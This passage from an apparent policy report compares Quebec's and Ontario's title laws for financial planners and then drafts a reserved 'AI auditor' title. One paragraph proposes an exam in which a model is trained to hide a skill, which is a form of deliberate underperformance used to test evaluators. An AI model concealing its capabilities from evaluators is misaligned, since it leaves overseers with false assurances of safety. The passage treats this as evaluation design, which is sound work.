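The regulation's list of restricted titles ends with a general rule that nobody may use a title containing "financial planner", "financial planning", "financial adviser", "financial consultant" or "financial co-ordinator", even with other words in between. The rule covers "Senior Financial Planner" and "Financial Planning Coach", though the regulation names neither.

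The results for someone with no credential or licence are quite different in the two provinces:

| Title | Quebec | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Financial Planner | Fits the banned pattern | Fits a banned pattern |
| Financial Advisor | On the banned list | Requires an advising credential |
| Financial Consultant | On the banned list | Fits no banned pattern |
| Financial Security Advisor | Requires an insurance certificate | Fits a banned pattern |
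| Private Wealth Advisor | On the banned list since 2007 | Fits no banned pattern |
| Wealth Manager | Not on the list | Fits no banned pattern |
| Retirement Planner | Not on the list, but might count as offering planning | Uncertain |

In Quebec, people who sell life insurance must use the title "Financial Security Advisor", according to the Chambre de la sécurité financière's *Professional titles*. The same guidance prohibits "certified financial planner" because Quebec does not let planners add adjectives to their title. In Ontario, Certified Financial Planner is an approved credential.

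Quebec's pattern is also clumsy, because the English version, read literally, covers "financial security advisor", in which one word separates "financial" from "advisor", and even "financial planner" itself. Section 465 presumably protects people entitled to these titles, since the offence, as the Ordre des administrateurs agréés quoted it in 2015, is to use a title similar to "financial planner" without authorisation.

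A list tells people in advance which titles they may not use. The woman in Gatineau can check it in a minute, while in Ottawa she had to guess how FSRA or a tribunal would judge "Retirement Planner". But a list applies regardless of context. The Ordre asked whether the "financial coordinator" of an engineering project was breaking the law, since the regulation applies to anyone who uses the title. People are unlikely to confuse that person with a financial planner, so Ontario's test would probably allow the title.

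Lists also go out of date. The Autorité des marchés financiers published a proposal to add "private wealth advisor" for comment on November 25, 2005, and the change took effect 21 months later, in late August 2007, according to its *Title of private wealth advisor (PWA) now considered similar to title* (2007). The *Regulation to amend the Regulation respecting titles similar to the title* (2007), as printed in the Gazette officielle du Québec, shows that this was the first amendment since 1999.

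The English and French versions of that amendment differ slightly. The French title means "private wealth manager", which the Chambre de la sécurité financière lists as a forbidden title in its English guidance, but the English regulation does not include it. The regulation also has no general rule on other languages, whereas Ontario's Act covers equivalents in any language. A planner who advertises in Spanish or Mandarin might therefore avoid Quebec's title restrictions, but not its ban on offering planning services.

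Ontario's test needs no amendment when someone invents a new title, but it depends on a regulator willing to apply it to names that are not obvious copies. As written, Ontario's rule is broader, but Quebec's bans more of the titles that uncredentialed people would want to use. A 21-month wait to add each title would be a more serious problem in AI, where job titles change quickly.

### The Professional Code's two classes

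The Professional Code divides Quebec's licensed professions into two classes. In the first, which includes physicians, members of the order have an exclusive right to practise. *Titres professionnels et leurs abréviations ou initiales*, a list of professional titles, places physicians under article 32 of the Code. In the second, which includes chartered administrators, members have only a reserved title. Article 36 prohibits non-members from using the chartered administrator title, or one that might lead people to think they hold it, but does not stop anyone from managing a business. The classes overlap in practice, as the rules for psychologists show.

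Under Article 26, only a statute can grant exclusive practice, and only where protecting the public requires barring people without the order's training from the work altogether. The decision must take into account what the work involves and how much freedom people normally have in doing it.

Financial planners belong to neither class, because they have no order. Their institute asked for one in 2004, and the Office found that planners met all five factors in article 25 of the Code: the knowledge they need, their independence and the difficulty outsiders have in judging their work, the personal trust clients place in them, the harm they could do, and the confidential information they see.

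The Office nevertheless recommended against an order in 2008. It considered the existing system satisfactory, and most planners also did other financial work that an order was poorly suited to supervise. Only 17 of the 238 individuals who responded to its consultation had opposed an order, but most of the 238 sold planning services and stood to gain status from one. Nearly all the regulators, banks and other institutions that took a position saw no need for an order.

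The Office spent little time on exclusive practice. The institute had not asked for it, planners' usual working conditions did not seem to require it, and there was no agreed definition of the work to be reserved. The Office added that the title rules already left outsiders few ways into the field. The Ordre des administrateurs agréés later said there were dozens of ways to offer planning under other names, which is hard to reconcile with the Office's view.

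In its 2015 brief, the Ordre opposed giving one group exclusive control over offering planning, and argued that anyone with the skills and tools should be able to do so. In the brief's summary, though, it called for the law to specify which planning services only planners could offer, which sounds like a plan to reserve more of the field.

It asked for a narrower definition. It wanted sections 56 and 101 to refer to planning for personal and family wealth, because the existing words could also cover a manager who plans how a factory will pay for new machinery. It defined this planning as a process of gathering information and analysing a client's situation to produce advice, financial statements, projections and a plan. It also wanted to replace the list of similar titles with an open-ended test like article 36, or at least to make major changes to the list.

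In one recommendation that went further, the Ordre proposed that only planners be allowed to make forecasts and projections in personal financial planning, and that chartered administrators and accountants have the equivalent role in business management. This would have made part of the analysis a reserved activity and benefited the Ordre's own members.

Quebec does not seem to have adopted the proposal. The AMF's guidance still refers to "financial planning services" without the narrower wording, and the former Chambre's list of forbidden titles still includes "Financial Coordinator". The Ordre used to supervise planners among its members under an agreement with the AMF, which let them call themselves financial planners without an AMF certificate if they had the Institute's diploma and followed the Ordre's rules. That agreement ended on March 31, 2025, and chartered administrators now need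 the AMF's certificate to use the title.

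## Checking whether the title laws are known, obeyed and enforced

Even a well-drafted title law protects clients only if they know what the title means, people without the credential stop using it, and the regulator acts against those who don't. Most of the evidence on these points comes from Ontario, where FSRA has surveyed consumers and published reports on compliance.

### What clients know

FSRA surveyed 1,005 adults in Ontario and released the results in October 2024. Only 14% had heard of the new rules on the two titles, according to FSRA's *Financial Advisor and Financial Planner Research* (2024), while 16% knew that people had to meet minimum standards of education and conduct to use them, and 17% knew that FSRA had approved credentialing bodies.

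Respondents answered online in December 2023, and FSRA weighted the answers by age and gender. An online survey is not a random sample, so the figures could be somewhat off, but no plausible error would turn 14% into a majority. The survey's date is a bigger limitation, because awareness may be higher now. The law was then less than two years old, and FSRA had not yet launched the Check Credentials Tool, its public register of credential holders.

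Awareness of Ontario's law on financial planners and advisors was only a little higher among people with more at stake. It was 18% among those who had worked with a planner or advisor, and 24% among those with at least $500,000 invested. Having money at risk may therefore not be enough to make businesses that buy AI systems find out what the title "AI auditor" means.

The law can help clients who don't know it exists. Most people in FSRA's 2020 survey already believed the government regulated planners' and advisors' credentials, and the law has since made that belief more accurate. A client who trusts the title "financial planner" without knowing why is better off if everyone who uses it has passed an exam.

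But that client has no reason to be wary of someone with a different title. When FSRA asked respondents which titles on a list were similar to "Financial Planner", they most often chose "Investment Planner" (68%), "Financial Consultant" (66%) and "Wealth Planner" (54%). None of these fits the patterns that FSRA treats as too close to the protected title, although Quebec bans "Financial Consultant". People who find two titles similar don't necessarily confuse them, but the answers suggest that someone without a credential can easily find a lawful title that makes much the same impression.

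Only 20% of respondents felt confident they could explain the difference between the two protected titles, financial planner and financial advisor, down from 31% in 2021, before the law took effect.

FSRA then asked how likely people were to seek out someone with one of the titles, now that Ontario regulates them, and 56% said they were likely to. Only 33% said they had been likely to seek out a financial professional before. This is weak evidence about behavior, because most respondents had just learned of the law from the survey, but it suggests that people trust a title more when they hear it is regulated. Participants in focus groups reacted similarly, according to FSRA's *Using research to improve Ontario’s Financial Planners and Financial Advisors Sector* (2024). Whether the extra trust helps or harms clients depends on whether the people with the title deserve it.

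Anyone can print "Financial Planner" on a business card, but the Check Credentials Tool, which came later, lets people check whether he is on FSRA's register, which he can't add himself to. The tool only helps people who look. Among respondents who had worked with a financial professional, 29% remembered asking about skills, credentials or licences when choosing one, and 49% said they hadn't.

The register may be more useful to firms and journalists than to individual clients. Nine insurance firms that FSRA worked with in 2025–2026 all use it in routine reviews of their agents' files. Advisor.ca, a trade publication, used it to count 18,848 holders of planning credentials in March 2026, up 9.7% in two years (*In Ontario, FP credential holders up nearly 10% over two years*, 2026). A register of AI evaluators could help reporters in the same way, since few of them could judge an evaluator's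 competence themselves.

### Compliance among insurance agents

After the transition period for advisors ended in March 2024, FSRA reviewed financial professionals' online advertising and saw signs that people selling life insurance were using titles without the right credential. FSRA sent an information sheet to about 60,000 insurance agents and began working with seven firms to address this. By 2025–2026 it was working with nine firms, both insurers and the agencies that distribute their policies. Together they represented slightly more than half of the province's licensed insurance agents.

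The nine firms told FSRA that they had carried out about 2,000 reviews of agents' titles, found about 500 agents breaking the rules and corrected about 200 of those cases. On those figures, the firms found violations in about 25% of reviews and corrected about 40% of them.

Neither percentage is an estimate for all agents. FSRA does not describe how the firms chose whom to review, and a firm that starts with agents who call themselves advisors on social media will find far more violations than one that picks names at random. FSRA also added two of the nine firms because it had already seen agents there using titles without credentials. All the numbers come from the firms, which have an interest in looking diligent. The exercise did not cover planners and advisors who work outside life insurance, such as those in bank branches.

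If the nine firms represent roughly 30,000 agents, the 500 offenders they caught are a little under 2% of them. The true share at those firms was at least that high, but the reviews can't show how much higher. There is no real basis for applying the 25% rate to all 60,000 agents, which would give 15,000 offenders.

Another problem with the 40% figure is that the 200 agents, "who had previously been non-compliant" according to FSRA, might include some the first seven firms caught a year earlier. The firms say they are still working with the remaining offenders and will discipline them if necessary. Some firms have sent warning letters.

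Even with these limits, the results show that more than a year after the deadline for advisors, hundreds of agents at large, regulated firms were still using titles they had no right to. The firms appear to have corrected about 200 of these cases without formal orders or hearings, which is cheap and quick. But FSRA regulates both the firms and the agents, and the firms can discipline agents who ignore them. A regulator of AI titles could not rely on firms in this way unless another law gave it authority over them.

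### Supervision by the credentialing bodies

A title can also mislead when its user has the right credential but the body that awarded it is not supervising her properly. In 2024–2025, FSRA reviewed all five credentialing bodies and found faults in five areas. Some bodies had been slow to publish disciplinary decisions or had sent FSRA inaccurate data. Others had not followed up with people who failed checks on their continuing education, had missed their own deadlines for complaints, or had not reviewed their curriculum on schedule.

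A year later, FSRA reported progress on most of these points, but the body with the slow complaints process had not yet shown that its changes were speeding up cases. FSRA also found that one body had no efficient way to investigate when another regulator appeared to have disciplined one of its credential holders.

FSRA is also dealing with a body that reported former credential holders inconsistently for the Check Credentials Tool. If a planner has lost her credential, a client who looks her up needs that record to be correct.

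All five bodies have procedures for reporting people who use the titles without a credential. Some run automated internet searches, which FSRA praised as good practice. FSRA describes these as searches for misuse of the body's own credentials, so they might not catch someone who calls himself a financial planner without claiming a credential.

### The Ferreira case

On October 22, 2026, FSRA (2026) announced a case against Victor Ferreira, a licensed insurance agent. FSRA alleges that he used the title "Financial Advisor" without an approved credential, and it proposes to revoke his licence to sell life, accident and sickness insurance. Ferreira has asked for a hearing before the Financial Services Tribunal. FSRA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December, so the allegations remain unproven.

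The title is only part of the case. FSRA also alleges that Ferreira's "past and present conduct" shows he is too incompetent or untrustworthy to be an insurance agent. In 2024 it had proposed to refuse to renew his licence, alleging that he had not paid earlier penalties and had made misstatements in licence applications (FSRA, 2024). The 2024 announcement did not mention his title. The new case is therefore weak evidence of what FSRA would do to an agent whose only offence was calling himself a financial advisor.

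A proposal to revoke a licence also does not always lead to revocation. Ferreira's earlier case ended in January 2025 with conditions on his licence, according to FSRA's *Enforcement Annual Report, Fiscal 2024-25*. FSRA had also proposed to refuse to renew a mortgage agent's licence, but the Tribunal told it to renew the licence with conditions, as FSRA (2026) announced on December 4.

The most important feature of the Ferreira case for an AI law is that the threatened penalty comes from insurance licensing. The title law itself provides only for orders to comply, but Ferreira needs a licence to sell insurance, so FSRA can threaten his livelihood. The uncredentialed woman in Ottawa, who gives advice but sells no insurance, has no licence for FSRA to revoke.

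Most AI evaluators don't need a licence to test models. Under a law copied from Ontario's, a regulator could order an unqualified evaluator to stop calling herself an AI auditor, but it could not stop her from testing models. A chartered professional accountant who audits AI systems has more to lose, but only because a different law licenses accountants.

FSRA's enforcement report gives no sign that the regulator often uses the title law on its own. In 2024–2025, FSRA imposed 80 sanctions across the sectors it regulates, including about $1.2 million in penalties. The report groups these by sector and has no category for planners and advisors. A title case against an insurance agent might be in the life insurance figures, but FSRA recorded no compliance orders in that category in 2023–2024 or 2024–2025. This may partly reflect its general policy of seeking voluntary compliance before starting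 enforcement. These figures don't show whether the title law would deter someone who refuses to cooperate and has no licence to lose.

### Title cases in Quebec

Quebec has a longer record. *Truth in labelling comes for Ontario advisors* (Shin, 2022) cites a spokesperson who said the AMF started 70 cases over title violations from 2017 to 2021. The AMF opened 20 in 2017, 27 in 2018, 10 in 2019, 5 in 2020 and 8 in 2021.

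The fall may mean that people became more careful, or that the AMF spent less time looking. The count also doesn't show how the cases ended, or how many involved "financial planner" instead of another restricted title, such as "financial security advisor". It does show that violations were still occurring about two decades after Quebec began regulating these titles.

The 500 offenders in Ontario include every agent the Ontario firms caught, while the 70 cases in Quebec are only those the AMF opened. The difference therefore doesn't show that Quebec's law works better.

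The AMF also guides the industry on titles through a guide to business cards, which it published in 2000 and updated in 2013. In a quiz that Shin based on the guide, a card that gives only the title "Advisor" fails because that title is not authorized.

### Whether the standard is high enough

Even if everyone obeyed Ontario's law, the title would guarantee only that its users met the minimum standard. Some investor advocates think the standard for "Financial Advisor" is too low. Naglie (2025), in *Ontario's title protection regime represents progress, but risks remain*, argued that the standard lets people use the title even if their main job is selling investments. Clients may expect an advisor to help with taxes, retirement and debt, and may not realize that commissions could influence the recommendations. Naglie preferred Quebec's approach, which he said makes clear who is there to sell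 products.

This concern applies to many advisors. The licence to sell mutual funds is the most common credential among Ontario's advisors, and its share is growing, according to Finance et Investissement's *La possibilité d’un rehaussement des compétences des conseillers demeure sur la table* (2026).

FSRA's consumer survey gives Naglie some support. Among people who had worked with a planner or advisor, 48% had expected help with tax planning at their most recent meeting or other contact, but only 21% received it. For retirement planning, the figures were 69% and 43%. Fifty-five percent said the services came with the sale of a financial product. These answers show that many clients expect more than they get, though some may have received the missing help at other times. They don't show that the advice was bad.

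In 2020 the Investor Advisory Panel, which represents investors' views to the Ontario Securities Commission, raised a more basic objection. It cautioned that protecting a title does not regulate the whole activity of giving advice or guarantee that clients can recover their losses, according to Advocis' *Title Protection for Financial Advisors and Financial Planners in Canada* (2026). Raising the standard for advisors would not answer this objection, because people could still give bad advice under another title.

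Advocis, an association of financial advisors, accepts that title protection is not a complete substitute for regulating advice. It defends two narrower aims, giving meaning to titles that people already rely on and giving clients somewhere to complain. Without a law, it argues, someone with no training benefits as much from an impressive title as someone who has studied for years. This is a good argument for some standard, even a modest one, although Advocis's members also gain when other people can't use their titles.

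Advocis itself wants a higher standard for advisors, covering insurance, investments, retirement and estates. But it wants every province to protect the titles before the standard is reviewed, so its disagreement with Naglie is largely about timing. Waiting is risky because a standard is harder to raise once thousands of people have qualified under the old one and built their businesses around the title.

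FSRA has not ruled out a change. *FSRA open to strengthening requirements for financial advisor title* (Schriver, 2024) reported that a senior FSRA official said in March 2024 that the regulator was already reviewing the system and gathering evidence, and would keep assessing it. FSRA had committed to publishing an evaluation by the end of its 2024–2025 fiscal year, but Investment Executive's *FSRA continues to explore title protection harmonization* reported that it missed that deadline. In June 2026, FSRA's industry advisory committee discussed gaps in the system, and FSRA recorded a suggestion that it release a report on its findings.

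Neither side in this debate cites a study that measures whether the law has made financial advice better. FSRA's survey, which covers awareness, confidence and satisfaction, found that 64% of people who had worked with a planner or advisor were satisfied. But clients often can't tell whether a financial plan is sound, which is one reason for regulating the titles. Advocis proposes to judge success by awareness, use of the register, complaints, enforcement and a decline in misleading titles. Those are sensible measures of whether the law is working as a title law, but all of them could improve while the quality of the advice stayed the same.

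Researchers could test directly whether advisors with credentials give better advice. They could send people with the same income, debts and goals to advisors with and without credentials, and ask experts to grade the advice without knowing who gave it. Until someone does this, a drafter can cite Ontario as evidence that a province can set up and run a title law, but not that a title makes professional work more reliable.

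### Other provinces

A New Brunswick law similar to Ontario's took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *New Brunswick moves forward with title protection legislation* by FCNB, the province's financial regulator. FCNB approves credentialing bodies and their credentials, as FSRA does in Ontario. People who were already using the titles without an approved credential have two years to qualify as advisors and four to qualify as planners, so the law will not apply fully until 2030.

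Saskatchewan passed its law in 2020 but was still working on the rules in May 2026, when its regulator said the work was in the "last stages" and expected to finish by the fall (Schriver, 2026, *Potential for increased FA proficiency still in play*). Its proposals would require advisors to know more about financial planning than Ontario does, which would partly address Naglie's criticism. Manitoba held a consultation in 2023 and, by mid-2026, was still studying the responses and watching other provinces.

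New Brunswick's law took effect before FSRA had published its evaluation of Ontario's, so New Brunswick's decision to follow Ontario is not evidence that the model works. The different starting dates could help researchers test it. They could grade advice in Manitoba and New Brunswick now and again after 2030 to see whether it improved more in the province with the title law.

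## Drafting a reserved title for AI evaluators

A legislator who wants a title law for AI has to choose which words to reserve, decide who may use them, set a standard and find someone to enforce it. Ontario was able to build on existing financial credentials, but most AI credentials are new. People who evaluate AI systems also still disagree about what to call their work.

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audited algorithms, evaluated models, wrote technical standards or trained auditors, including METR's head of policy. They conducted the interviews between November 2024 and February 2025 for two research and advocacy groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Fifteen interviews can't show how common an opinion is, and several interviewees came from organisations that sell audits or certificates. But a title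 law would affect these people directly, so their disagreements are a good guide to which parts of a draft will cause problems.

### Choosing the words

"AI auditor" is the obvious title, because the public already thinks of an audit as an independent check. Other occupations use the word too. Accountants audit financial statements, internal auditors check their own employer's controls, and management-system auditors check whether a company follows a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. Some interviewees with experience in finance told Groves and colleagues that "audit" has a specific regulatory meaning and that people should not use it informally. Others found it useful for explaining their services to clients.

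The phrase is also ambiguous. Danielle Supkis Cheek, an accountant at the auditing software company Caseware, advises against the term "AI audit" in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, because people may confuse it with a financial audit in which the auditor uses AI. "AI auditor" could also mean a program that performs audits by itself.

"AI safety auditor" avoids most of these problems and is closest to the claims the law is meant to protect. But few people seem to use it, so few would have to change anything, and someone without the credential could still use "AI auditor". A regulator might find the two titles confusingly similar, but a drafter shouldn't rely on that. The word "safety" may also suggest that the holder can declare a whole system safe, when she may have tested it for only one danger.

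"AI evaluator" describes METR's work better than "auditor" does, but the phrase is so ordinary that reserving it would restrict many harmless uses. Program evaluators judge whether public programs work, and one who studied a hospital's trial of an AI tool could reasonably call herself an AI evaluator. So could someone paid to rate a chatbot's answers. Accountants are also moving towards the word. Supkis Cheek's company calls its product an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in many places.

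"AI assurance professional", the usual term in Britain, has the same problem. The UK government defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. This includes red teaming, in which people attack a system to find harmful outputs, and assessing the system's effects on society. A client would learn little about what someone can do from a title that covers all these jobs.

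| Reserved title | Existing uses it could collide with | Titles that would probably stay free |
|---|---|---|
| AI auditor | Accountants, internal auditors, management-system auditors | AI evaluator, AI assessor, red teamer |
| AI safety auditor | Workplace safety auditors | AI safety researcher, AI safety specialist, possibly AI auditor |
| AI evaluator | Programme evaluators, people who rate chatbots' answers | AI auditor, model tester, red teamer |
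| AI assurance professional | Accountants, software quality assurance staff | AI auditor, AI evaluator, AI risk adviser |

"AI auditor" looks like the best of the four. Clients would probably trust it most, and a rule like FSRA's for planners, which bars adding words to the title, would also cover "AI safety auditor". The law should treat "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "model" as equivalent to "AI", since people in the field already call themselves algorithm auditors. It should also exempt accountants and internal auditors who only use AI in their ordinary audits.

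A drafter should avoid "certified" in the title, because people in AI apply that word to individuals, firms and products. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they go on sale. Many readers would take "tested by a certified AI auditor" to mean that someone had certified the model.

### Individuals, teams and firms

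Ontario gives its titles to individuals, which makes it clear whom to discipline, but teams usually carry out evaluations. Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that the work requires technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and experience in managing risk, and that one person was unlikely to have all three in depth. They preferred a team of specialists.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The team testing the model might include a virologist, a software engineer and a statistician, none of whom could pass an exam in the others' fields. If the title requires some knowledge of all three fields, it may go to a fourth person who manages the project and understands each part only roughly.

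The law could give the title to organisations instead. That would suit work done by teams and cover firms' advertising, which Ontario's law does not cover. But a firm could keep its title after its best evaluators had left, and small firms and independent researchers might not be able to employ every kind of specialist. Assurance firms in Britain, particularly small ones, already have trouble finding and keeping people with the right skills, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

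Accountants have a better approach, in which licences belong to individuals but their teams must have enough expertise in the subject, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The law could likewise require an AI auditor to bring in a virologist for questions about viruses. It could then let a firm advertise AI audits if an AI auditor leads each one, which is stricter than Quebec's rule that a firm must act "through" a planner.

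The drafter must also decide whether a developer's own staff can hold the title. Groves and colleagues distinguish first-party assessments, done by the company itself, from second-party assessments, done by an outsider under contract, and third-party assessments, done by an outsider without one. They admit the line between the last two is often unclear. METR's work on Anthropic's 2026 models was probably second-party even though it was unpaid, because METR worked under terms agreed with Anthropic.

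If in-house staff qualify for the title, a developer can announce that its own AI auditors found no serious danger, and the title will make the announcement more persuasive. If they don't, the law excludes people who do most of the testing and often know the systems best. The most reasonable compromise is to let them hold the title but require them to name their employer whenever they use it.

### What the current credentials test

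ISACA, an international association for people who audit computer systems, launched its Advanced in AI Audit credential in 2025. Candidates must already hold an audit or accounting credential. Canadian chartered professional accountants can apply if their work is to audit IT systems or advise on them.

The exam has 90 questions, and 33% of it covers governance and risk, according to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*. Another 46% covers AI operations (ISACA, 2025), including techniques for testing AI but also data management, security threats and incident response. The remaining 21% is largely about using AI to carry out audits, which shows how easily the two meanings of "AI audit" get mixed up.

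One multiple-choice question in ISACA's *Free AAIA Practice Quiz* covers how generative adversarial networks, an older technique for producing realistic images, improve their output. Someone could answer it correctly without having tested a model. AAIA holders renew the credential every three years through continuing education and don't retake the exam, according to the *Certification* entry in O*NET OnLine, a US database of occupations.

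Other credentials cover ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard against which Schellman certified Anthropic. PECB gives its *ISO/IEC 42001 Provisional Auditor* certificate to people who pass a lead auditor exam and accept its rules and code of ethics, and it lists no experience requirement at this level. The certificate covers audits of management, and even those can be superficial. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria with the least possible effort or an enormous amount.

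The engineering association IEEE runs a certification program called CertifAIEd, which requires a year of experience using AI at work, a course and an exam. It teaches people to apply IEEE's ethics framework, which covers accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. IEEE aims it at human resources staff, insurance underwriters and lawyers, among others. The certificate lasts three years. IEEE publishes a register of holders, which would help a regulator.

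A newer certificate comes from the Association of Governance, Risk and Compliance (AGRC) and BABL AI, an American firm that audits algorithms. AGRC's *New professional certification equips GRC professionals* (2026) describes six chapters, mostly on governance and regulation in different countries. The chapters include some testing for bias and performance, which is closer to evaluating a model than most of the ISO material is. The announcement doesn't mention an exam.

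Licensed accountants work under established standards on evidence and independence, and they already report on whether technology companies have adequate controls over security and privacy. The Journal of Accountancy, which the American accountants' institute publishes, argues that this makes them well placed to evaluate AI. They are well placed to check whether a developer followed its own safety policy. But the licence alone doesn't show that they can find a model's dangerous abilities, so they would depend on the specialists on their teams for that.

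None of these credentials appears to require candidates to test a frontier model, one of the most advanced AI models. The hard part of that work is often elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can. If a model fails to write working malware, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions or too little time. An inexperienced evaluator could easily report that the model lacks the ability when the test was at fault, and the developer would then have an expert's false assurance that the model can't write malware.

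A regulator that followed Ontario's approach and accepted existing credentials would make this worse. If it approved CertifAIEd, a human resources manager with a year's experience of using AI could take the course, pass the exam and become an AI auditor. A developer could then hire her to review a model for cyberattack risks and truthfully say that an AI auditor had done it.

Separate credential tracks for technical and governance work would help. In research for the UK government, the Alan Turing Institute found that technical audit roles need deeper knowledge of complex systems, while governance roles need more leadership and strategy. The law could require AI auditors to state with their title whether their credential covers testing systems or auditing management. Few people in Ontario can explain the difference between a financial planner and a financial advisor, so many members of the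 public would probably miss this distinction too, but journalists and corporate buyers might notice it.

The testing track should include a practical exam. Examiners could train a model to hide a particular skill, then give each candidate a few days and a fixed computing budget to test it. They would grade whether the candidate found the skill and whether her written conclusion claimed more than her results supported. The second criterion matters more for addressing overclaims, and it would still be useful after the exam's model became outdated.

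### Who should award the credential

The credentialing body needs to be independent of the developers whose models its members test. This is hard because developers employ many of the people who know enough to write the exam. A drafter could let these employees help with technical questions but keep them off the board and the disciplinary panels, and require the body to disclose any money it receives from developers.

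Evaluators' own interests are also a problem. Groves and colleagues asked interviewees who should certify AI auditors and found no consensus, with many suggesting their own organisation. Interviewees did generally agree that governments or national accreditation bodies should support certification in some form. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted body of that kind, people with other motives could capture the industry.

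The body must also be able to punish bad work. ISACA requires certificate holders to follow a code of ethics and can revoke a certificate for cheating on the exam. But to judge whether an evaluator misreported her results, a disciplinary panel has to see her test records, which her contract with the developer may forbid her to share. METR had to accept heavy redactions when it assessed AI research at Anthropic. The law could require AI auditors to sign only contracts that let them show evidence to their disciplinary body in confidence.

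Ontario's system of several competing bodies is risky for AI evaluation, because each body earns fees from the candidates it attracts and so has a reason to keep its credential easy to get. Groves and colleagues quote an interviewee who said that some certifications "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it was hard to tell them apart. A reserved title would solve that problem only if everyone who held it had to meet the same standard.

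Quebec avoids this by relying on one institute, but a single body can become slow or expensive, or favour the firms that dominate it. One interviewee complained that the auditing requirements in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, were so demanding that the market had largely gone to the four biggest accounting firms. It would be better to let several bodies teach and supervise AI auditors, and have the regulator set one exam for all auditors. The bodies could then compete on price and teaching, but not by lowering the pass mark.

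### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government is trying to build the profession before deciding how far to regulate it. In September 2025, it compared certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms, and chose to start with individuals. It thought certification could usefully start with auditing, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance. But it thought setting up a regulated industry body immediately "may be premature".

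The government had good reason to be careful. It estimated that the country's AI assurance industry employed about 12,500 people, but it couldn't tell how good their services were. It also found the quality of existing certifications hard to judge, and wrote that no organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, issued any of them. PECB now lists UKAS among its accreditors, but that accreditation may be newer than the government's statement or may not cover PECB's AI certificates. A regulator should check which certificates an accreditation covers before relying on it.

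The government promised to set up a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information auditors need from their clients. The consortium launched in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for British IT workers. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, UKAS and the national standards body among the consortium's members, and describes five workstreams with results due within a year.

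BCS expects that people will probably show that they follow the code through a professional register. The consortium has not yet decided whether the profession should use certification, which involves training for a qualification, or registration, which assesses the skills and experience people already have. In its own policy recommendations, BCS calls for AI practitioners to be professionally registered, ideally with chartered status.

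TechUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that a year after the plan came out, work on the code and the skills framework was under way, but Britain still had no agreed framework and no professional body to set and uphold standards. TechUK is the industry's trade association and leads the consortium's advisory group. Slow progress isn't surprising for a group that started in June, but it suggests that an Ontario or Quebec legislator who wants to borrow a finished British standard will have to wait.

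### Is the field ready for a fixed standard?

Many people in the field think it is too early to say what a competent AI auditor must know. Methods for evaluating frontier models are still developing, and a result may no longer hold after the model changes. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the methods for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. A certificate based on the earlier methods would have gone out of date quickly.

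New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of legislators settling on a method early. It requires bias audits of automated hiring tools using the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, such as men and women. Many interviewees thought the ratio measured risk poorly, and one pointed out that it ignores accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would probably do well on it. Some interviewees still saw the law as a useful step because it made audits more normal.

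A reserved title could also keep out the most capable people. Another interviewee said that "people in the trenches" already had plenty of expertise and didn't need another certification. If they refuse to take the exam, the credential may come to signal inexperience, and clients who insist on hiring someone with the title will get a weaker evaluator.

The main reply is that people already rely on this work. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a speech in September by Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS. Logan accepted that the field was still emerging and its boundaries were "not always neat", but said that organisations were becoming desperate for assurance. She compared AI to medicine and law, where societies learned, sometimes painfully, what happens when nobody tests expertise. Groves and colleagues likewise argue that uncertainty about what works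 shouldn't delay the use of assurance, as long as the rules can change with the evidence.

They make seven recommendations, which are more cautious than a title law and do not include reserving a title. They want the field to define which skills everyone needs and which belong to a specialism, and to certify people in separate tracks. They also call for government support for training, standards for particular uses of AI as well as general ones, and more assurance at companies that use AI, not just those that build it. The last two recommendations are to show clients how assurance helps their business and to build a strong ethical culture.

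Both sides are partly right, because some of the necessary knowledge changes much more slowly than the rest. Statistics, experimental design, conflicts of interest and the habit of reporting what a test did not cover will matter for any future model. A regulator could test candidates on these now and make the part of the exam on current testing methods expire after a year or two. The exam wouldn't turn someone with no experience into a frontier evaluator, but it would exclude people who mistake a failed test for proof of safety.

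The objection is still stronger against a reserved title than against a voluntary certificate. If a voluntary standard is wrong, good evaluators can ignore it. Under a title law, they would have to pass an exam based on that standard or give up the title. It is therefore safer to try a voluntary code and skills framework first, as Britain is doing, and a province could use the results in its own law. If legislators decide to act sooner, they should at least require the regulator to review the standard every two years.

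### Two model clauses

The clauses below reserve the title "AI auditor" but let anyone do evaluations. The Ontario version covers only individuals and adds the two disclosures proposed above. The Quebec version also covers offers of service, so it has to define an AI audit, although Quebec's law never defined financial planning. Quebec could put the disclosures in a code of ethics and the list of similar titles in a regulation.

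In Ontario's style:

> No individual shall use the title "AI Auditor", its equivalent in another language or a title that could reasonably be confused with it, unless the individual holds an approved AI auditing credential, in good standing, from an approved credentialing body. An individual who uses the title shall state with it whether the credential covers testing AI systems, auditing how those systems are managed, or both, and shall name any AI developer that employs the individual.

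In Quebec's style:

> No person may use the title of AI auditor or a similar title listed by regulation, or purport to offer AI audits, without a certificate from the regulator. A firm without a certificate may offer AI audits if a certified individual leads each one. An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of an organisation that develops or uses one, against stated criteria, followed by a report of the results.

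## Testing AI safety claims against the two laws

The table below applies the two model clauses to six ways a safety claim can reach the public. "Lawful" means only that the clause does not prohibit something, though another law might.

| Case | Ontario-style clause | Quebec-style clause |
|---|---|---|
| A person without the credential signs as "AI safety auditor" | Breach, if people could reasonably confuse the title with "AI auditor" | Breach, if the regulation lists the title |
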